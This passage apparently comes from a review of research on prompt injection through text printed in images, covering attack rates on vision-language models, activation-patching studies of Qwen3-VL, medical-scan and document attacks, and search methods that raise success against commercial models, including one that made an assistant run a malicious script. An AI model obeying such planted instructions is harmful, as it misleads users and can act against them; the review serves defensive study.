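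The scoring favors GPT-4o in one respect. An agent gets credit for changing its plan to follow a copyright notice, whether or not the user had the rights to the picture. The notice gives the agent information, and the best response might be to ask the user whether they have permission.

Other results also count against the idea that stronger models resist better. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested twelve models, including versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason before answering, on instructions placed in scenes. It concluded that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more robust. Attacks worked best when the user asked for a judgement or directions. Signs in a scene are useful for choosing a route, so a model may treat the attacker's text as evidence.

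Low attack success rates can also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Its successor Opus 5 did much better in tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. On a general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These tests aren't specific to images, so they can't replace a test with receipts, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that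 more capable models are more likely to obey strangers' instructions.

The older findings still hold for the least capable models, which can't be hijacked by a printed order because they can't follow it. Among more capable models, hijacking depends on whether the model treats the order as its own task, and models of similar ability differ greatly in this. The next section covers causes in training.

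### Printed instructions that the user wants followed

A test of printed instructions is incomplete without cases where the model should follow them. For example, a student might ask for help with a photographed worksheet that has printed instructions to answer in full sentences and show each step.

Li and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 and later added newer models. They printed the questions from eight existing benchmarks below the pictures and gave the models only the resulting images. On MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, GPT-4V scored 67.7 with typed questions and 63.5 with printed ones. On OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 fell from 61.27 to 0.38 and Qwen-VL-Chat from 56.6 to 0.01.

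The open models failed partly because they did not treat the printed question as one they should answer. When the user typed a line telling the model to answer the question in the image, Qwen-VL-Chat's OKVQA score recovered to 30.75, and InstructBLIP's rose from 0.07 to 25.44. The typed line also asked for one word or a short phrase, which suits OKVQA's scoring, so part of the recovery may be due to answer format. The line made no real difference to LLaVA on MM-Vet.

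LLaVA may also have had trouble reading. In a check of 30 images, GPT-4V transcribed almost every printed question correctly, while LLaVA picked up many of the words but often changed the meaning. Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) report in *Cure or Poison?* that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP can recognise printed questions accurately, but tend to describe the picture when they receive no typed request. When a typed prompt told them to answer the printed question, the two models said "yes" to 99% of questions about whether an object was present. Wang and colleagues argue that the text distracted the models, but one would expect the same result from a model that only partly reads the question.

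Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, answered the printed questions without any prompting. Its accuracy was 84.3%, slightly higher than its 80.2% on typed questions. In Chang's tests, the same model followed only about 2% of the overlaid text. The tasks differ, but the most obvious explanation is that Chang's user had also typed a request, while here the printed question was the only one. A low attack rate therefore doesn't mean that a model can't follow printed instructions, or that it won't when there is no competing request.

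Printed rules can also conflict with a user's request for good reasons. In a small informal test, *Visual Prompt Injections* (Gunness, 2025) asked models to write a comment containing an advertisement for a website, given a screenshot with or without a rule against advertising. In Google's AI Studio, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the advertisement on all ten sites without the rule and refused on all ten with it. In the consumer app, Gemini always wrote it. ChatGPT and Mistral complied with the user every time. Claude refused even on sites without a rule, so its refusals don't show whether it was following the printed rule. The ten sites gave nearly identical results and amount to little more than a single test.

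The site owner has no authority over Gemini, but the rule is a fact about the site relevant to whether the user's request is acceptable. If Gemini declines because of that fact, it is not obeying the owner.

### Recognising an attack

A model that ignores a printed line as irrelevant gives the same answer, "14.60", as a model that recognises the line as an attack. One indirect way to tell them apart is to make the line more blatant. If a model has learned to spot attacks, it should obey less often when the line explicitly orders it to disregard earlier instructions.

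*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) used invisible characters in typed text, so it tests the effect of wording but not the reading of images. The override phrasing lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet. The phrasing seems to have acted as a warning sign for Opus and GPT-5.2 and as emphasis for Sonnet.

Chang and colleagues tried similar phrasing in printed text on the GPT-4o image editor. Adding the override phrase raised the success rate of misleading commands from 7.78% to 16.89%, so there was no sign that GPT-4o had recognised it as hostile. Putting the same phrase before a harmless notice against editing the picture cut the notice's success rate from 42.40% to 22.00%. The phrase may have made the notice look suspicious, or the extra text may have distracted from it.

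### Do models warn the user?

A warning is the most direct evidence of recognition and the most useful result for the user. But for suspicious lines in images, the available evidence consists of examples of warnings, not counts of how often models give them. Liu's three tests don't include warnings. Kimura and colleagues sorted replies by whether the model did the user's task, the attacker's, both or neither, so a reply that gave the right answer and warned about the printed order would count the same as one that never mentioned it. Likewise, the zero success rate for Opus 5 means that the attacks failed, but we can't tell from it whether the model told the user about them.

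The examples come from a second test by Gunness, which asked models to find the real login button on a screenshot that also contained four decoys, some fake buttons and some planted instructions. ChatGPT (o4-mini) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet remarked that some of the decoys looked like advertisements, but Gunness noted such remarks informally and did not count how many replies contained one. ChatGPT still chose a decoy on 6 of the 20 sites, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 9. Claude 4 Sonnet ignored the planted instructions but chose a decoy on 16 sites, mostly, it seems, because of the fake buttons.

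Counts from two studies of typed text suggest that models notice more than they mention. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave 14 models conversations that had been tampered with and asked them only to continue. Fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering, including those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best at detecting it when asked. The 1% figure shouldn't be applied to instructions in images, such as a line on a receipt, because altered conversation history is a different problem and developers may have trained their models harder on such instructions. But the study does show that a model that can detect something when asked won't necessarily warn the user about it.

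*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) examined whether models report the hints they see in questions. When a notice said that their reasoning was being monitored, the study scored them as having seen the hint in 90.0% of trials but as mentioning it in only 33.2%. The strongest version of the notice raised the mention rate to 39.5%. An explicit instruction to report hints raised it to 100%, but the models then also reported hints in 150 of 220 trials without hints (68.2%).

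False alarms on that scale would make warnings useless. Suppose one receipt in a thousand contains a planted line and the model catches them all. If it also raised false alarms on only 1% of ordinary receipts, the user would see about ten false warnings for every real one. Telling a model to look for attacks may therefore improve its score on a test made up entirely of attacks while making it less useful in practice. Separate detectors, covered with the countermeasures, face the same problem.

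It is equally unclear whether a model that warns also finishes the task. The closest count comes from VisualLeakBench, where Claude 4 tended to disclose data and then advise caution, which shows that a model can complete a task and warn in the same reply. But those warnings were about the user's own note, and no outsider had tried to instruct the model.

Testers could get the missing count without much difficulty by scoring warnings separately from obedience. They would also need to include clean receipts and receipts with innocent requests, such as "keep this receipt for returns", because a model that warns about those too hasn't recognised an attack.

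## Experiments on training and on the model's internal states

Tests of a model's answers can show that it reads a printed instruction without following it, but not why. Researchers have looked for the reason in how developers train models and in the values a model computes while it processes an image. Both approaches need access to a model's weights, so nearly all of this work covers small open models.

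### The training hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues propose that the modality gap arises because models learn obedience mainly from typed instructions. This explanation rests on how developers train models. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further on pairs of requests and good responses. In this second stage, called instruction tuning, the model learns to do what a user asks. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives typical examples of the typed requests that accompany pictures in this training, such as a request to describe the image or to say what is written on a sign. In each case the typed words set the task and the picture is the material to work on. If the picture were a receipt with the "marigold" line, the correct response to a request to say what is written on it would be to copy the line out.

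If the hypothesis is right, instruction tuning should make models much more likely to follow typed instructions than printed ones, and training on instructions in images should make them more likely to follow printed ones too.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Zhang and colleagues used DirectInject, their test of planted tool calls, to test the first prediction on four open models, each available in base and instruction-tuned versions.

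| Model | Typed, base → tuned | Image, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0.0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% |

After tuning, obedience rose more for typed instructions than for instructions in images in all four pairs. Qwen3.5-9B gained 66.6 points with text and 4.8 with images, and InternVL3.5-1B gained 76.2 points with text and nothing with images. The other two pairs provide little further evidence. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/42, which suggests that each one comes from only 42 cases. If so, Qwen3.5-0.8B obeyed in seven more typed cases and five more image cases after tuning, and InternVL3.5-38B in three more typed cases and one more image case. Chance could easily produce differences that small.

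InternVL3.5-38B also fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, because its base version already called the attacker's tool in half of the typed cases and hardly ever in the image cases. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the gap is largely absent in base models, but they acknowledge in their appendix that some base models have a large one. Their more careful reading is that the results support the claim that tuning widens the gap, but not that tuning is necessary for it.

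A more mundane possible reason for the base models' low success rates is the required output format. An attack counted only if the model produced a tool call that software could execute, and a base model may fail to do that regardless of how it interprets the instruction.

Instruction tuning doesn't make models more likely to follow every typed instruction. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, on attempts to make a customer-service assistant abandon its role. Tuning lowered the compliance rate from 65% to 28%. In the system prompt, they instructed the model to answer only questions about the company's products and to decline everything else, so a model that followed instructions better would be expected to resist more of these attacks. Because a developer's tuning teaches many things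 at once, comparing released versions can't isolate the effect of typed instructions.

### Teaching models to follow printed instructions

Zhang and colleagues tested the second prediction by changing the training themselves, which is stronger evidence. They took 14,973 harmless prompts with requirements that a program can check, had Qwen3.5-27B-Instruct answer them, and kept the 12,379 answers that met every requirement. They then turned each prompt into an image and trained three open models (Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen3-Omni-30B) to give the answer from the image alone. The models went through the examples once, and none was an attack.

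After this training, all three models obeyed planted instructions in images more often, with the rate over 392 trials rising by 13 to 19 percentage points. The result is more convincing because the training differed from the test. In training, the image was the whole request, whereas in the test the planted instruction competed with a request the user had typed. The models were also trained to write answers that met set requirements, yet they became more likely to call an attacker's tool.

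The training adjusted only small add-on weights in the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. The increase therefore comes from how the language model processes visual tokens, though this could include reading them better.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train a second set of models on the same prompts as typed text, and they didn't measure how the models responded to typed attacks after training. The training may simply have made the models more likely to follow instructions in general. The researchers acknowledge both omissions and say the result supports an explanation based on training but doesn't prove that training caused the original gap.

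### Models that operate screens, and closed models

If the hypothesis is right, the protection that images give is a side effect of current training and could disappear. Zhang and colleagues predict a much smaller gap in models trained to operate screens, though they didn't test this. Such models learn from screenshots, where the correct next step often depends on words in the image, such as the text of a dialog box for confirming a choice. This training gives them practice in acting on printed text, even if the developer never meant to teach them to follow instructions from strangers. A developer could offset the effect by also training the model to resist injection.

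Training for accuracy could have the same side effect. *Reading, Not Thinking* narrowed the gap in task performance between typed and pictured text by training models on images paired with reasoning written for the typed version. The method resembles Zhang's fine-tuning because the model learns to treat a pictured question like a typed one. The paper did not measure obedience to instructions in images, so whether this training also makes a model easier to hijack is an open question.

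The hypothesis explains much less about closed models. Outsiders usually can't get their base versions or training data, so they can't repeat either experiment. In Zhang's main test, GPT-5.4 mini never obeyed an instruction in an image, while Grok 4.3 obeyed in most cases. Grok's developer may have trained it on more instructions in images, or OpenAI may have trained its model against injection in ways that happened to work better for images. Without the training data, researchers could make the hypothesis fit almost any rate after the fact.

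A general habit of treating pictures as material to describe also doesn't easily explain differences within one model. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, readily follows printed instructions to replace its answer but not to append a marker, and such a habit should have reduced compliance with both.

### How activation patching works

A model computes a vector for every token in its prompt and updates it at each layer. In activation patching, a researcher copies some of these vectors from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. Patching gives better evidence of causation than a correlation, such as the one between embedding distance and attack success, because the researcher changes the internal state directly.

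*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the vectors from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied vector carried enough information to change it. If it stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else.

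For the café receipt, the researcher would prepare a second receipt on which the extra line mentions the word "marigold" but doesn't ask for anything. If the researcher then copied the vectors for that line from the model's run on the original receipt into its run on the second, the model might answer "marigold" although nothing on the second receipt tells it to.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying changes what the experiment tests. Copying the command's states into a neutral run tests whether they are sufficient to produce the behaviour, while copying neutral states into a run with the command tests whether the command's states are necessary. Suppose a model stores a command in two places and either copy is enough to make it obey. Adding one copy to a neutral run will produce obedience, but removing one copy from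 the original run will change nothing, so a researcher who tried only the removal could wrongly conclude that the place it was removed from was unimportant.

### Late layers in text models

Wen and colleagues used patching to find where text models determine whether to comply with an injection. They averaged a model's internal states over runs where it resisted, then inserted this average at the last token of the prompt in runs where it would otherwise have complied. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, inserting the average had little effect up to layer 18. At layer 24, it made the model resist in about 90% of the runs.

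Yet a simple classifier could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions using the states in the very first layer. A model's states can therefore contain information about an attack at a depth where changing them barely affects the reply. (The same distinction matters for images, where a classifier can also find information that turns out not to control the answer.)

The effect was much smaller outside the researchers' own test set. On varied attacks from two public collections, the rate at layer 24 was 12%. When the commands were in retrieved documents, which is closer to the receipt, the average from the resistant runs did no better than random numbers of the same size. But a clean average from direct attacks worked in 95.5% of cases on a smaller set of such documents. The evidence that the late layers matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they matter.

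### Producing obedience without a command

Liu and colleagues applied patching to Qwen3-VL-8B, but at the positions of the planted command instead of the end of the prompt. For each document they made one version with the command and another that rewrote the command as a neutral description. Both versions were either text or page images, so the patch never mixed the two. If A is the set of positions that the command occupies and h the model's states there, the difference between the runs is

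$$\delta_A = h_A^{\text{command}} - h_A^{\text{neutral}}.$$

Adding this difference to the states at the neutral run's positions turns them into the command run's states, and subtracting it from the command run's states does the reverse. The researchers made the change only while the model processed the prompt, then let it write its answer without further changes.

They used 60 documents to choose where to patch and kept the other 131 for the test. Of the eight depths they screened, patching at layers 5 and 11 (counting from 0) had the strongest effect. These layers are much earlier than those in Wen's results, but the findings are compatible. The command enters the model at its own positions, and by the late layers the relevant information has probably moved to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins.

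A large enough disturbance of any kind might make a model behave oddly, so Liu and colleagues added two controls. One replaced the difference with random numbers of the same overall size, at the same positions. The other added the real difference at the wrong positions, later in the document.

Qwen never carried out an operation when given the neutral documents alone. Adding the command's states at the right positions made it carry out all three operations (appending a marker, reformatting the answer and replacing it), whereas neither control ever produced one. The patch worked better in text than in images for every operation. In images it worked best for replacement and worst for appending, the same order as in Qwen's ordinary behaviour.

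Subtracting the difference stopped Qwen from carrying out any of the operations, in text and in images. For images, this is weak evidence that the command's positions matter, because random numbers also stopped all the appending and reformatting, and at layer 11 they stopped replacement as well. Qwen's compliance with printed commands may just be easy to disrupt. The results from adding states are much better evidence, because random numbers never made Qwen follow a command that wasn't there.

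### The attempt to change the target

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the same positions also determine which words the attacker gets the model to output. They put two random codes in each document, with a command to use one of them. On the receipt, this would be like printing both "marigold" and "thistle" with a command to use "marigold". They then replaced the states at the command's positions with those from a run in which the command specified the other code.

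With typed documents, in the append test at layer 17, Qwen produced the new code in 55.28% of trials and the original code in none. When the researchers patched in states from a matching run, it produced the original code about as often (56.60%), so the patch had changed which code Qwen produced in nearly all the trials where it would have obeyed the original instruction.

With images, Qwen never switched to the new code in the reformat test at layer 17. It used the original code in 59.38% of trials, the same rate as with matching states. The append test provides little evidence about images, because Qwen hardly ever appended a code in that setting, even with matching states.

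The failure is surprising because the states at the command's positions contained the requested code. A classifier trained on them at layer 11 identified it in 98.44% of the image runs. Yet changing that information made no difference to the code Qwen printed. Either those states did not influence the choice of code, or Qwen was also getting the code from somewhere else.

### Hiding the command's positions

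Liu and colleagues tested this by selectively blocking attention, the mechanism through which each position in a language model receives information from other positions. They prevented every position outside the command from attending to the command's positions in all 36 layers, both while Qwen processed the prompt and while it wrote the answer. As controls, they blocked attention to an equal number of other positions or, for images, to the whole page containing the command. The table gives the share of trials in which Qwen did exactly what the command asked.

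| Hidden positions | Append, text | Append, image | Reformat, text | Reformat, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.63% | 53.13% | 83.33% | 79.17% |
| Equal number elsewhere | 93.75% | 48.96% | 86.46% | 80.21% |
| The command | 0.00% | 46.88% | 0.00% | 76.04% |
| The whole page | – | 0.00% | – | 0.00% |

(The rates with nothing hidden are much higher than in the previous experiment, so the percentages from the two shouldn't be compared directly.)

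The zeros for text are almost guaranteed, because nothing about the command can reach the answer if no other position can take in information from it. They mainly confirm that the block worked. The image columns are more informative. There, hiding the command's positions reduced appending by only about 6 points, little more than hiding an equal number of positions elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder had already spread information about the command across the page's visual tokens. A typed word enters the language model as a vector that depends only on that word, but visual tokens come from an encoder in which patches of the page first exchange information. A token for a blank margin can therefore carry information about a sentence elsewhere on the page.

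A further test strongly supports this explanation. The researchers kept the command's positions hidden and replaced the visual features for the rest of the page with features from another version of the page, which had identical pixels everywhere outside the command. When the replacement came from a page without a command, Qwen stopped obeying. When it came from a page that asked for the other code, all of Qwen's answers matched those it gave to that other page with the command's positions hidden. Since the pixels outside the command were the same, the encoder must have carried the code into those features.

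This also accounts for the failed redirection, because the rest of the page still held the original code when the researchers changed the states at the command's positions. It may explain why adding a command's states to a neutral image worked less well than it did in text, because the neutral version of the line would have spread across the page and competed with the patch.

But spreading doesn't explain why Qwen obeys printed commands less often. The encoder presumably spreads a command to replace the answer just as it spreads a command to append a marker, yet Qwen obeyed the replacement command on most pages. The attention tests covered only appending and reformatting, so they can't show why replacement is different.

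### Masking a suspicious line

Suppose an application tries to defend against the "marigold" line by discarding the visual tokens that cover it, after the encoder has processed the whole photograph. Liu's results suggest that the command could survive almost intact in the remaining tokens. Painting over the line before encoding should work better, since Qwen stopped obeying when the rest of the page had the features of a page that never contained the command.

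Hiding the whole page after encoding also stopped the attack, and in Liu's tests it hardly affected Qwen's answers to ordinary questions, presumably because the evidence for those answers was on other pages. A receipt usually has only one page, so hiding it would also hide the total.

Another experiment found that a model can still read text after this kind of masking. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) replaced the visual tokens over some letters with an average of the tokens elsewhere in the image, again after encoding. The accuracy of a model trained to read that kind of lettering fell from 90.5% to 87.0%. Masking progressively wider margins around the letters lowered accuracy to 77.0% and then to 71.5%, with 38% of the image's tokens replaced at the widest margin. Replacing the same number of tokens in the background had almost no effect. The experiment tested whether the model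 could read the text, not whether it would obey it, but the results suggest that a slightly larger mask wouldn't be enough.

Models may handle objects differently from text. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that three models relied on the tokens covering an object both to name it and to locate it. So a masking method that works on objects when applied after encoding could still fail on printed text.

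Another possible defense is to suppress the model's ability to read. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) identified a direction in the internal states associated with reading text, and removing it impaired reading while largely sparing counting and spatial tasks. This might suit an application that counts chairs in photographs, but a model processing a receipt would be unable to read the total as well as the planted line.

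### How far the Qwen results reach

Liu studied internal states in only one open model, which has about 8 billion parameters, and used only clean pages drawn by software. On a crumpled receipt, a command might spread differently, or too little of it might be legible for it to spread.

The researchers also chose which layers to patch, and made the initial choice using the append command. Patching layers 11 and 17 failed to redirect the code in images, but patching other layers might have worked. Patching one layer at a time can miss information that several neighbouring layers share, although *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same overall pattern with one layer as with three in the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, on other visual tasks. The attention result doesn't depend on the choice of layers, because the block covered every layer.

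Models with other designs could give different results. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama-3.2-Vision reads images through dedicated attention layers, whereas Qwen3-VL places visual tokens directly among the text tokens. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that information about printed text is concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL but in early layers of Phi-4 and InternVL. Layers 5 and 11 are therefore unlikely to be the right layers to patch in every model. Spreading within the encoder is more likely to occur in other models, because many vision encoders let patches exchange information across the image, but Liu and colleagues demonstrated it only in Qwen.

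Models that reason at length before answering may be harder still to study this way. When Wen and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason first, the best patch changed its behaviour in only 21% of cases. In tests with agents that use tools, patching a single token did no better than random numbers at any layer. When a model takes many steps, the computation that determines whether it obeys may be spread across those steps, so a patch at a single position would miss most of it.

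## Tests on receipts, invoices, forms and medical scans with persistent attackers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote a few instructions in advance and counted how often models obeyed them. A real attacker can revise an instruction that fails and try again, and probably wants something more valuable than getting a model to write "marigold". For example, an employee might add a line to the café receipt, hoping the company's expense software will pay out more than 14.60.

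A realistic test of that risk gives the model a specific user task, such as reporting the total, because a printed instruction is much easier to follow when the model has no competing task. The attacker should control only the image, since otherwise typed text could be what makes the model comply. The attacker's goal should also be consequential, such as a bank transfer, which a model has more reason to refuse than saying a harmless word and which fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues add that the attack should work without access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for commercial models. Every earlier method they reviewed either relaxed one of these conditions or failed when they tried it on current models.

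### One fixed instruction on medical images

Hospitals often receive scans from outside, on discs or through servers, so someone could alter a scan before it arrives. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested what a model would report about an altered scan. They used images of 18 confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and stained tissue slides. The user asked for a description of the image and supplied an answer template with a field for abnormalities.

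The injected instruction was to report that the organ looked healthy. The researchers put it in the typed message, in the image, or in another image just before it. They printed it in large clear type, small type, or dark grey on black. A physician then judged whether each reply missed the cancer.

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Published ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
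| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate (ASR) here is the increase in the share of cancers a model misses, so models that already miss many cancers look more resistant than they are. Reka Core missed 41% of cancers without any injection, so its ASR could not have exceeded 59%. Assuming the injections never helped a model find a cancer, they hid about 86% of the cancers that Reka Core would otherwise have reported. The figure for GPT-4o is also about 86%, although the two models' ASRs are 16 points apart.

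These rates also pool typed and printed instructions, so none applies to printed instructions alone. Both kinds did harm in almost all observations, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An instruction in the preceding image did less harm. Low contrast cut the miss rate for Claude 3 Opus from 69% to 14%, below its 35% with no injection. A hidden attack is unlikely to have improved its diagnoses, so the 14% figure probably reflects the small number of cases.

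Clusmann and colleagues counted a reply as harmless if it reported no abnormalities but added that it had ignored them as instructed. A doctor would notice that warning, but software that copied only the template field into a patient's record would leave it out.

The researchers also added a reminder about medical ethics to the prompt. This lowered the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't reliably help the other three models. All the tests took place between June and September 2024, so the rates don't show how current models would respond.

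In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, a later study by an overlapping team, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used somewhat newer models and more specific questions. They showed four models 100 clips of surgery and asked, for instance, whether there was bleeding or whether a sponge was in view. When misleading text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen2.5-VL. Text shown only briefly at the start lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 71%.

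Typed injections reduced the accuracy of the same two models to 45% and 21%, so injections in the image were about as harmful as typed ones. The modality gap may still hold, because the text printed in the clips of bleeding made a false claim about the scene, that there was no bleeding, rather than giving an order. Lee and colleagues' experiments with factual passages had already suggested that models can rely on a claim in an image at least as much as on a typed one.

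The false claims worked whether they denied bleeding or asserted it. On ten clips without bleeding, text asserting that bleeding was present reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Making the text look like a readout from the surgical equipment weakened the attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI's o4-mini-high was right only half the time with or without this styling. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers occasionally included a warning that text in the video didn't match the scene, though the surgical study doesn't report how many did.

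### Document images and up to 1,600 attempts

Chen and colleagues tested newer models and gave the attacker far more attempts. They took the first 100 different images from the validation set of DocVQA, a collection of document images with questions about their contents. The user asked one of those questions, and the attacker could add only one line at the top of the page. In one example, the user asked about a page of advertising while the attacker wanted the model to delete a software repository.

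The attacker could send altered images to the model and see its replies, up to 1,600 times for each task. In the main test, the attacker knew the user's question but not the system prompt. The attacker had one of two goals. One was to get the model to reveal any of the invented personal details in the system prompt, which it was supposed to keep secret. The other was to make the model call a tool that the system prompt reserved for explicit requests from the user. The call counted only if the function name and every argument were correct.

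| Model | Earlier method, tool call | New method, one attempt, tool call | New method, full search, tool call | New method, full search, private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 85% | 82% |

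The earlier method, which also prints an instruction on the image, never exceeded an 18% success rate on the three commercial models. Three attacks that compute changes to the pixels reached at most 10% on any model. For tool calls, the full search reached at least 47% on the commercial models and 85% on the open ones. For private data, it reached at least 90% on the commercial models and 82% on the open ones.

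For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, nearly all of the increase came from additional attempts; with one attempt, the new method did about as well as the earlier one. Successful attacks on Claude typically took 17 rounds of 32 images, or about 540 images, while the median for Gemini 3.1 Pro was one round. The 47% is therefore the share of tasks for which the search eventually found an image that worked, not the chance that any given planted line will succeed.

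Private data was easier to obtain than a tool call for four of the six models. On Qwen3-VL-32B the search always succeeded at both, and on InternVL it did slightly better with tool calls. A disclosure counts as a success if the secret appears anywhere in the reply, so its wording can vary much more than a tool call's.

Even an attacker with only one attempt on the victim can practise beforehand on the same model from their own account. They probably can't know the user's exact question. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving lines from the search onto other pages with other questions, where they worked in 30% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate test, images tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. An attacker who knew neither the question nor the model would probably do worse, but neither test covers that case.

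All these images arrived as part of the user's message. Many applications instead fetch a document with a tool, and the researchers expect the attack to be weaker there because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority. They didn't test this. (They did test several defences, which a later section covers.)

They also tested a setting in which the attacker could send a typed message with the image. They simulated OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people can connect to a chat service, with a system prompt that warned against instructions from outsiders. The attacker tried to overwrite one of the files that the assistant reads each time it starts, so that a single success would also affect later sessions.

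Typed messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that combined typed messages with an image succeeded in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. One combined attack also worked on a real OpenClaw assistant, which downloaded and ran a malicious script. The typed and combined attacks used different kinds of wording, so the result doesn't prove that an instruction is more effective in an image, but a developer who had tested only typed messages would still have missed the danger.

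### Pooled attacks and seven human testers

Zhang and colleagues also gave attackers many attempts, but they compared images with text, which Chen's main test did not. They used banking tasks from AgentDojo, such as adding up a month's spending. The attacker's instruction was in a tool's output, which the model received as text or as an image.

Two automated methods and seven experienced human testers searched for attacks. The testers worked 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000, and could see the model's replies and tool calls after each attempt. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked at least once. The researchers then ran every attack found by any of the three methods again on six models, in both forms, and counted a case as a success if any attack worked.

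| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The benefit of images to attackers ranges from very large against Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost nothing against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two success rates fit 6 and 5 successes out of 42 cases, although the paper gives the number of cases as 45. For GPT-5.5, they fit 8 and 7. A difference of one case could easily be chance, so we can't tell from this test whether images help at all against Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

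With the default system prompt, Haiku obeyed none of the attacks in the trials that the paper describes, often because it put off payments when details were missing. The researchers therefore used a prompt telling it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. Haiku's fall from 97.6% to 9.5% applies to a model told to act without checking, which is plausible in an automated payment system but not in a chat with a careful assistant.

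Among the human testers' attacks, requests that resembled ordinary paperwork worked on more models than claims of authority did.

An attack that works as text may fail as an image until someone adapts it. In the DirectInject tests, one of the two automated methods tuned attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as text, and these succeeded in 14.3% of cases when converted to images. Attacks tuned as images from the start succeeded in 56.1%. But with the other method, attacks on GPT-5.4 mini in AgentDojo succeeded more often when the search used text (21.3%) than when it used images (4.0%). A tester who searches with only text or only images can therefore miss attacks that the other would find.

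GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the printed instructions in DirectInject when tested with the seven fixed wordings from the earlier comparison. Under the pooled automated attacks, GPT-5.4 mini obeyed in 17.8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 10.7%.

### How eight attempts can close a gap

An attacker may not need a search that long. Liu and colleagues wrote 16 versions of each of their three commands and ranked them by how well they worked on 30 documents. They then tried the versions in that fixed order on 60 other documents. The command always had a page to itself, and a document counted as a success once any version had produced exactly the requested output.

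When the attacker tried one version of a command, Qwen3-VL-8B appended the attacker's text 37.37 percentage points less often if the command was in an image than if it was in text. The gap fell to 3.33 points when the attacker tried eight versions. Qwen's compliance with commands to reformat the answer reached 100% in both text and images. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's gap also shrank for appending and reformatting, but remained for replacing the answer. GPT-5-nano kept a clear gap for all three commands however many versions the attacker tried.

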